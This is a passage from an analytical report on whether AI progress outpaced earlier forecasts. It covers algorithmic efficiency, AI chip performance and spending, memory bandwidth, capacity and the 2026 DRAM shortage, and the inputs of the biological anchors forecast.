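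The same paper finds that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, several months before those releases. That result is only suggestive, because the paper's method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Forecasts of fast progress may have been right for the wrong reason. *AI 2027* and several economic models assume that efficiency rises smoothly with time, regardless of growth in computing power. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the past gain came from a few rare inventions whose benefits grew as laboratories bought more chips. Extrapolating a trend can't predict the next such invention, and the gains would slow if growth in computing power slowed.

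Algorithms have therefore probably improved faster than the 2020 evidence suggested, but the case is weaker than for mathematics or revenue. A guess in 2020 that efficiency would double every year would still fall within the range of every later estimate in the table of yearly gains.

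## Have processors improved faster than expected?

AI processors have improved faster than Moore's law would suggest, but the number that companies bought was a bigger surprise. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold after inflation, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Some expectations were far too high. If a trend that OpenAI published in 2018 had continued, the largest training runs would now be hundreds of thousands of times larger than any known run.

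### Four measures of progress

Computing power has grown at a different rate per chip, per dollar, per watt and across all the chips sold.

| Operations per second | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip, since 2015 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Per watt, leading chips | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| All chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

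The rate for single chips comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and the rate per dollar from its *Trends in AI*, both updated in November 2026. The rate per watt comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Juniewicz and You (2026) estimated the total in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Speed per chip has grown faster than performance per dollar because chips have become more expensive. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, launched its P100 in 2016. Its GB300, on sale since 2025, is roughly 200 times as powerful as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing, according to Epoch AI.

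The rate of improvement in computing per watt is less certain. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives both a 40% yearly gain and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year means doubling in about two years. The overview also lists NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, as providing roughly three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020, which works out to 32% a year.

### Earlier expectations

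In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Most of these components are transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. Moore's law strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed.

By that standard, AI chips have roughly kept to the schedule. The P100 had about 15 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, a 14-fold increase in eight years, compared with the 16-fold increase that Moore's law implies. However, the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each with only seven times as many transistors as the P100.

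The looser version of the law, that computing power doubles every two years, would have produced a 23-fold gain in the nine years between the P100 and the GB300. The actual gain per chip was almost nine times that, but the gain per dollar was only 1.6 times that. Someone who planned around the looser version would have badly underestimated the best chip available, but only moderately underestimated what a fixed budget could buy.

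The semiconductor industry's own joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, predicted in its last edition in 2015 that shrinking transistors further would stop making economic sense after 2021, and that manufacturers would stack components instead. The date was too early, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began mass production of denser transistors in late 2022 and again in late 2025.

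The roadmap was more accurate about the direction of change. NVIDIA made its H100 (2022) and B200 (2024) chips with versions of the same manufacturing process, and got most of the B200's extra speed by using more silicon. Transistors kept shrinking, but this contributed less to improvements in AI chips than it had before.

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Training compute depends on how many chips a developer uses as well as how good they are. Amodei and Hernandez did not promise that this growth would continue, but they warned against being confident that it would soon stop.

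Growth in the computation used for the largest AI training runs slowed sharply. The largest run in the 2018 analysis, for the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, used roughly 2 × 10^23 operations. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to the research publication Our World in Data. That is 12 doublings in almost nine years, whereas the 2018 trend would have produced 31. About half of all notable models, including many of the newest, have no published estimate, so a larger run may exist, but even one 100 times larger would add fewer than seven doublings.

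In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the OpenAI trend could last at most a few more years and might already be ending. They expected cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many chips together to limit it.

If training compute kept growing 11.5-fold a year, training runs would soon cost more than any company could raise. Even if a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing each year, the cost would grow 7.7-fold a year, and a $5 million training run would become an $8 trillion one in seven years. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that training compute for leading language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, with costs growing 3.5-fold. At that rate, a $5 million run would become a $32 billion one in seven years, which the largest companies can raise.

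Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but they underestimated how much companies would pay to sustain slower growth. In 2023, the year after their paper, the computing power sold was growing about sixfold a year.

### How a chip becomes faster

Smaller transistors let designers fit more circuits into the same area, and each transistor can also switch faster or use less energy. Shrinking transistors was the main source of progress for most of the history of computing.

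A second gain comes from circuits built for one job. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary processor core fetches an instruction and a pair of numbers, multiplies the numbers, and starts again. A matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a tensor core, takes two small blocks of numbers and does all the multiplications and additions needed to combine them in one operation. The first tensor cores, in 2017, worked on four-by-four blocks and did 64 multiplications at once. The chip therefore spends less of its time and energy on fetching and more on arithmetic.

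Developers have also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, because neural networks tolerate rounding well. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do each second. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

Finally, manufacturers can make chips larger. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and NVIDIA's largest chips had almost reached that limit by 2020. To go beyond it, manufacturers place several pieces of silicon in one package and connect them so closely that they work as a single chip.

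In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured growth in speed without matrix units or the newer number formats. Speed on 16-bit numbers rose 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade. The rate of 1.6-fold a year for single chips gives 110-fold over the same period, so matrix units and shorter numbers would account for the remaining factor of about five. That estimate depends on the baseline growth rate, and another Epoch AI analysis put growth in raw operations at only around 20% a year.

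In 2022, NVIDIA advertised the H100 as about six times as fast as the A100 and listed the factors that combined to produce the speedup.

| Source of gain, A100 to H100 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More processing cores (132 instead of 108) | 1.2 |
| Faster clock | 1.3 |
| Matrix units that do twice as much in each clock cycle | 2 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2 |
| Larger package | 1 |
| Total | about 6.3 |

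Smaller transistors made room for the extra cores and the better matrix units. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, up from 54 billion in the A100, on almost the same area of silicon. The faster clock increased the chip's power draw from 400 to 700 watts.

The H100's advertised sixfold gain over the A100 includes a doubling from the use of 8-bit numbers. That doubling overstates the improvement more than any other part of the comparison, because the A100 could already process 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI counts one H100 as 3.2 A100s and lists typical prices of $25,000 for the H100 and $12,000 for the A100. By that count, the H100 has 1.8 times the A100's performance per watt and about 1.5 times its performance per dollar. The gain per dollar falls to about 1.3 times at the $30,000 that Epoch AI now thinks buyers paid for an H100 in 2023.

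The next generation's speed gains came from different sources. The B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations as the H100, and a factor of two comes from its second piece of silicon. A new 4-bit format doubles the advertised speed again for developers who can use it.

### Better chips or more chips?

The growth in total computing power splits neatly into two parts:

growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

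Based on Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold. That is 5.3 doublings, of which four came from higher spending and 1.3 from better performance per dollar.

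Performance per dollar also grew at close to its earlier pace. It had doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Extending that trend from early 2023 gives a 2.1-fold gain by the end of 2025, about 15% below the actual gain. Most of the improvement came late in that period. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

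Higher spending doesn't always mean more chips, since each chip may cost more. Epoch AI's sales estimates for NVIDIA and Google are detailed enough from early 2023 to count chips, so they show whether higher spending bought more of them at the start of the boom.

| NVIDIA and Google AI chips | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold in the quarter | 320,000 | 869,000 | 1.62 million |
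| Combined power, in H100s | 117,000 | 534,000 | 1.02 million |
| Power of the average chip (H100 = 1) | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

In 2023 both the number of chips sold and their average power grew. H100 sales rose from 57,000 to 422,000 a quarter, and as the H100 replaced the A100, the average chip became 1.7 times as powerful. Over the next nine months the number of chips almost doubled, but their average power barely changed, partly because NVIDIA was selling a weaker model, the H20, in China. Over the whole period, the number of chips companies bought grew fivefold, and the average chip became 1.7 times as powerful. These figures are estimates based on company accounts and analysts' reports, and H100 sales in late 2023 could be anywhere from 356,000 to 501,000.

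Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in individual supercomputers than in the market as a whole. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Single chips improved 1.6-fold a year over roughly the same period, and using more of them contributed another factor of 1.6, so the two contributed about equally. OpenAI's growth was closer to the market's pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Counted in doublings, roughly four fifths of that growth came from installing more hardware.

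Epoch AI's performance measure also understates how much chips have improved. It multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. If every buyer had moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers between 2023 and 2025, the useful gain per dollar would have been fivefold instead of 2.5-fold. Even then, spending would account for more than 60% of the doublings.

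A harder objection is that the two causes are not separate. Companies might have bought far fewer chips if the H100 had been no better than the A100, and fewer still if the models trained on them had disappointed. The division above describes what grew, but it can't show what would have happened with worse chips.

Supply could respond quickly because the industry already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that, before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. The same kind of chip suits AI, and factories can easily switch to a new design. Forecasters who thought of AI chips as a small specialist product could have missed how much capacity could be diverted to them. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, reported that by July 2026 AI chips brought in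 about a third of TSMC's revenue.

The money came from a small group of very large companies and, increasingly, from AI developers themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations would bring in.

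A forecaster who extrapolated past growth in computing capacity would have underestimated its recent growth. According to Epoch AI, the installed computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That average already includes much of the boom, because chips of the H100's generation make up 77% of the total. Across all the major chip designers, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over three years, growth of 2.3-fold a year gives a 12-fold increase, while 3.3-fold a year gives a 36-fold increase.

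Most of the surprise was therefore in how much buyers spent on chips. Chips were only slightly better value than past trends suggested, but spending went well beyond the point at which Lohn and Musser had expected cost to become a constraint.

Growth has slowed since 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA has started shipping its next chips, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

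### Capacity to run agents

Operations per second are a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run, because the arithmetic units often wait for data from memory or from other chips.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The ratio between them, about 1.8, is an improvement in hardware that a count of operations misses.

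This means better chips account for more of the growth. Suppose that better value contributed a factor of 1.5 to the 2.6-fold growth, in line with the yearly rate since 2023, and extra purchases contributed the remaining 1.7. If extra purchases also contributed 1.7 to the 4.6-fold growth, better hardware would account for the remaining factor of about 2.7, or almost two thirds of the doublings. This rough split suggests that people who use agents have benefited more from better chips than people who train models have. The index dates from 2026, so no earlier forecast used it, and nobody can say whether a gain of this size was expected.

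Manufacturers quote much larger figures. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, while keeping each agent above a required speed. The system connects 72 chips closely enough to share the work of one large model. The 20-fold figure is for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one required speed, and "up to" means that other workloads gain less.

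### Packaging and electricity

Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, while factories could make enough of the processor silicon itself. Packaging is the step in which TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Games consoles and phones mostly don't need this kind of package, so a factory that switched from game chips to AI chips still had to wait for packaging. The industry's worries in 2015 had been about the transistor, which was not what limited supply ten years later.

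Electricity is the other physical limit, and better chips do little to ease it. Performance per watt has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so each dollar of hardware still needs about as much power as before. At Epoch AI's typical prices, a billion dollars bought about 83,000 A100s, which draw 33 megawatts at full load, or 40,000 H100s, which draw 28 megawatts. A company that doubles its chip budget will need nearly twice as much electricity to run the chips it buys.

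At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, each year's new chips will need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

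The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site then had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and the largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The record for electrical capacity at one site doubled more slowly, about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Together, the two rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites improved by about 43% a year, close to the long-run rate for chips.

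A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone who wants power for next year's chips must have started already. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (October 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites, all due in 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, had forecast 43 gigawatts of new capacity for that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner thought about 25 more likely. SemiAnalysis sells its construction data, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the 40 sites alone would nearly reach Gerstner's figure. The firm now thinks the shortage could move from electricity back to chips.

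## Has memory kept pace?

Memory bandwidth has grown faster than its earlier trend, while the capacity of AI processors' memory has roughly kept to its own. Ordinary memory had been getting cheaper for decades when Nilsson wrote in April 2025 that memory capacity had evolved faster than expected, but within 18 months it cost several times as much, a rise the industry had not forecast.

### Why AI needs both capacity and bandwidth

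Memory capacity determines whether a language model fits, and bandwidth limits how fast it can answer, because the processor has to read the model's weights again for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Processors contain some very fast memory, called SRAM, but far too little to hold a large model. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this bandwidth limit by filling very large chips with SRAM. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), language models soon outgrew those chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

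That external memory is usually DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers. An ordinary computer has it on modules, currently of a type called DDR5, that sit some distance from the processor. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack up to 16 DRAM chips, join them with vertical wires and mount the stack beside the processor in the same package. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for one unit of each:

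| | HBM4 stack | DDR5 module |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 64 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,638 GB per second | 51 GB per second |
| Power | 40 watts | 12 watts |

The stack moves 32 times as much data per second but holds less. It is faster only because it has 2,048 data connections instead of 64; each runs at the same speed as one on the module. So many fine wires work only over a very short distance, which is why HBM needs the special packaging that limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. HBM also costs about three times as much to make as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*.

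### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 70 gigabytes of weights for each token. For a single user, its speed can't exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / 70 gigabytes

NVIDIA lists its newest processor, Rubin, with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. In January 2026, the company announced a higher figure of 22 terabytes per second. Wccftech reported this as 2.8 times the bandwidth of the previous generation, Blackwell, implying about 7.9 terabytes per second for Blackwell. The GB200 version of Blackwell has 192 gigabytes of memory.

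| One processor, 70 GB of weights | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed for one user (tokens per second) | 113 | 274 |
| Users needed to keep the arithmetic units busy | about 320 | about 460 |
| Users who fit in memory, at 2 GB each | 61 | 109 |
| Speed for each user when memory is full | 41 | 67 |
| Total speed when memory is full | 2,500 | 7,300 |

With one user, almost all of the processor's arithmetic capacity goes unused. If the weights are 4-bit numbers, 70 gigabytes holds 140 billion, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. At NVIDIA's advertised speed of 35 quadrillion operations per second, Rubin could do the arithmetic for 125,000 tokens a second, but its memory can deliver the weights for only 274. A faster processor with the same memory would not help this user. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a program for modelling AI hardware, gives a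 similar result for a smaller model. Raising memory bandwidth by 10% cut the delay between tokens by 8.8%, while raising arithmetic speed by 10% had no effect.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The processor reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so total output rises with almost no extra reading. If Rubin had to read only the weights, it could serve about 460 users at once before arithmetic became the limit.

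But each user also needs memory for a key-value cache, which holds numbers the model has already calculated for every earlier token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. If each cache takes 2 gigabytes, Rubin runs out of space at 109 users. It must then read all 288 gigabytes for every round of tokens, which cuts each user's speed from 274 tokens a second to 67. Total output is still 27 times what a single user would get alone. Both capacity and bandwidth therefore affect the cost of running a model. These figures are upper limits that real systems don't reach.

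### How software reduced the need

The example already saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, one of the most effective methods available. At 16 bits, the same 140 billion weights would take up 280 gigabytes and barely fit on one Rubin processor. There would be room for four users, and the speed for a single user would drop to 69 tokens a second. Reducing the weights to 4 bits is now relatively easy and loses little accuracy when a model is only being run, as Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI and Memory Wall*. Going below 4 bits is much harder.

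The mixture-of-experts design provides a second saving. DeepSeek-V3, which uses it, leaves up to 95% of its weights idle for each token, according to *FengHuang* (2025). Such a model could contain 1,400 gigabytes of weights but read only 70 gigabytes per token. It would run as fast for one user as the model in the example, but holding it would take five Rubin processors. The design therefore saves bandwidth and arithmetic but needs more memory capacity. The bandwidth saving also shrinks with many users, because different tokens use different parts of the model and the processors end up reading most of it.

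*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the store of past context can be as large as the model itself. Engineers shrink it by using fewer bits for each number or by compressing it in other ways. They also use paging, which assigns memory in small blocks as a conversation grows instead of reserving space for the longest possible conversation at the start. Cutting each user's store from 2 gigabytes to 1 would let Rubin serve 218 people instead of 109, each at the same speed.

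Developers can also save memory during training by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Gholami and colleagues say this can reduce memory use up to fivefold while requiring 20% more arithmetic.

None of this reduced total demand for memory. Developers built larger models with longer contexts, and reasoning models write thousands of extra tokens, all of which go into the context store. Ma and Patterson list reasoning, long contexts and mixture of experts among the reasons that models have become harder for hardware to run.

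### The memory wall

Computer scientists have expected memory to fall behind for a long time. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the problem its name and put dates on it. Their calculation starts from the average time a processor waits for a piece of data:

average time = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here p is the chance that the data is already in the cache, a small fast memory on the processor, and t_c and t_m are the times it takes to read the cache and DRAM. They assumed that processors would become 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%, and that 1% of requests would miss the cache. The average request would then take 1.5 processor cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. Since at least one instruction in five uses memory, a computer would spend all its time waiting for memory once the average passed five cycles, and a faster processor would make no difference. On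 these assumptions, they expected that to happen within ten years.

They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop improving. It did turn out to be wrong for ordinary computing. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) explained that caches had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and become much more sophisticated, and that processor clock speeds had also stalled by then. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* considers the assumption of a fixed cache miss rate to be the argument's main error.

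Language models brought the problem back in a slightly different form, because no cache can hold tens of gigabytes of weights. Wulf and McKee were worried about the delay on each request, while the example above is limited by bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server processors rose 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth rose only 100-fold. That is threefold every two years for arithmetic and 1.6-fold for bandwidth.

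NVIDIA's A100 had a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second in 2020. Extending the bandwidth trend from there would have given about 5 by 2024 and 8 by 2026. Blackwell reached 7.9 in 2024, and Rubin has 19.2. Nilsson's claim was therefore already true of bandwidth when she made it, and bandwidth has since moved further ahead of the trend.

The improvement in HBM itself was less dramatic. Ma and Patterson list six generations:

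| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 |

The values in both columns grew 16-fold in 13 years, doubling about every 39 months. Bandwidth per stack therefore grew slightly more slowly than Gholami and colleagues' trend, which doubles about every 35 months. The memory on each processor improved faster than the individual stacks did, partly because NVIDIA put more stacks on each processor, with eight on Rubin compared with five on the A100.

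NVIDIA also ran Rubin's stacks faster than the official standard. In April 2025 JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard, which allows up to 2 terabytes per second for each stack, or about 16 for a processor with eight stacks. Rubin's 19.2 is 17% more than the standard would give. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* described an early plan for Rubin with a bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second. The current figure is almost 50% more than that, although it is 13% less than NVIDIA announced in January 2026. These are some of the few expectations for memory that have dates, and most of them were too low.

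Even so, arithmetic speed has continued to grow faster than memory bandwidth. Between Blackwell and Rubin, the speed of 4-bit arithmetic rose 3.5-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. As a result, keeping Rubin busy takes about 460 users, compared with 320 for Blackwell.

For all the world's AI chips combined, however, Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than the 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing power. It estimates the total bandwidth of the chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. Bandwidth grew faster partly because buyers moved to chips with better memory, such as NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with 76% more memory.

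### Capacity

Nilsson wrote specifically about memory capacity, where the evidence for her claim is weakest. Gholami and colleagues found that the memory on a single AI processor had doubled about every two years. The H100 had 80 gigabytes in 2022, so doubling at that rate would give 160 in 2024 and 320 in 2026. Blackwell exceeded the first figure, with 192 gigabytes, but Rubin fell short of the second, with 288. If the trend is instead measured from the 80-gigabyte version of the A100 in 2020, it would give 640 gigabytes by 2026, more than twice Rubin's capacity.

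Progress in the underlying DRAM chips has slowed. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a single chip every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, to take more than ten years. Taller stacks of chips and more stacks per processor have partly made up for the slowdown.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. *FengHuang* calculates that operations per second per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from NVIDIA's V100 to the GB200. This probably overstates the gap, because an increase that large is hard to reach without counting the GB200's speed in shorter number formats, and shorter numbers also take up less memory.

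### Price and the 2026 shortage

The price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*. Most of the drop came before 2010. After that, the price fell only 12% to 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold drop takes 14 years or more.

In the years just before Nilsson's April 2025 paper, the price of ordinary computer memory fell slightly faster than expected. Ma and Patterson found that the cost of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, fell by 46% per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. But the price per gigabyte of HBM, the memory AI depends on, rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025.

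Prices of ordinary memory then rose steeply. A one-gigabyte DDR4 chip cost $1.65 on contract in April 2025 and $27.50 in October 2026, according to figures from the price tracker DRAMeXchange cited in 권 (2026), *[수출 1조달러 시대] 수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*. If prices had kept falling at the earlier rate, the chip would have cost about $1.30 in October 2026.

DDR4 is an old type of memory, so its price may overstate the shortage. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports broader estimates from the research firm Counterpoint. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, which implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. The industry supplied little extra memory even though buyers were paying far more for it.

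Yole Group's *The Memory Cycle Rewritten* reports that in 2025 analysts expected single-digit percentage price growth for early 2026, but average DRAM prices rose about 27% in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026. Forecasters had underestimated AI demand for memory, as they had for processors. Memory factories could not respond as quickly, so the unexpected demand raised prices instead of output.

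Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kinds of chip, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM made in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Most of the increase was profit, according to the manufacturers' results. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix kept almost 80% of its revenue as operating profit, and Samsung's chip division kept 72%, 권 reports.

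Ordinary memory became so profitable that its price caught up with HBM's. A two-gigabyte DDR5 chip had a contract price of $51 in November, or $25.50 per gigabyte, according to South Korean trade ministry figures in 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or roughly $7,000 to $13,000 for the memory on one Rubin processor. HBM prices are less certain than the others because manufacturers sell HBM under confidential contracts.

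Memory was already the largest cost in an AI chip before the worst of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects these companies' total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, the amount left for processors, buildings and everything else will fall by about 9% that year.

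Price growth has slowed since the summer. The price of the DDR5 chip rose 13%, from $45 in July to $51 in November. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further increase of 8% to 31% over the year. Supply may get worse before it improves. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. A new memory plant takes three to five years to reach meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. One person in the Korean industry told 권 that the plants now under way would not add much supply until late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest.

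## Why were so many forecasts too low?

Most forecasters who underestimated AI expected fast growth to slow down, started from old figures or did not extrapolate at all. The choice of questions also makes the record look somewhat worse than it was. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

### The biological anchors forecast

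In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecast when a developer could afford enough training compute for "transformative" AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report is a useful case because she forecast each input separately, so others could check them one by one.

Nobody knew how much compute a model with general intelligence would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that such intelligence is possible and based six guesses on it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes them.

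| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain but has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, long tasks | 10^33 | 10% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
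| A network that computes as fast as a brain, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nerve activity in the history of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% probability to all six being far too low. Task length here means how much experience a model needs before its developer can tell whether a change has helped. It is up to about 17 minutes for short tasks, 12 days for medium ones and 32 years for long ones.

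Cotra then projected what developers could afford:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

All three factors grow over time, so effective compute eventually passes one anchor after another. Her model gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The forecast's inputs are easier to check than its date, which nobody can score until someone builds AI that meets her definition. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander calls the forecast twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with the dates people now expect.

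### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander relies on work by John Crox, who in 2025 compared Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. The first two outcomes in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest come from Alexander.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 |
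| Operations per dollar | doubling every 2.5 years | doubled about every 2.5 years until 2023, slightly faster since |
| Algorithmic efficiency | up about 30% a year | up about 200% a year |
| Length of training runs | left out | runs became longer |
| Effective compute | up 3.6-fold a year | up 10.7-fold a year |

Cotra forecast spending well, but the tournament's superforecasters did much worse two years later, even though they had more evidence. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and that a run had already cost more than that by 2023. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, the date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

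The largest error was in algorithms. Cotra had warned that, of her four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, where algorithms improved by about 70% a year. She lowered this to about 30% for transformative AI because she assumed progress would be slower on such a broad goal than on a narrow task with a clear score, which researchers can work on directly.

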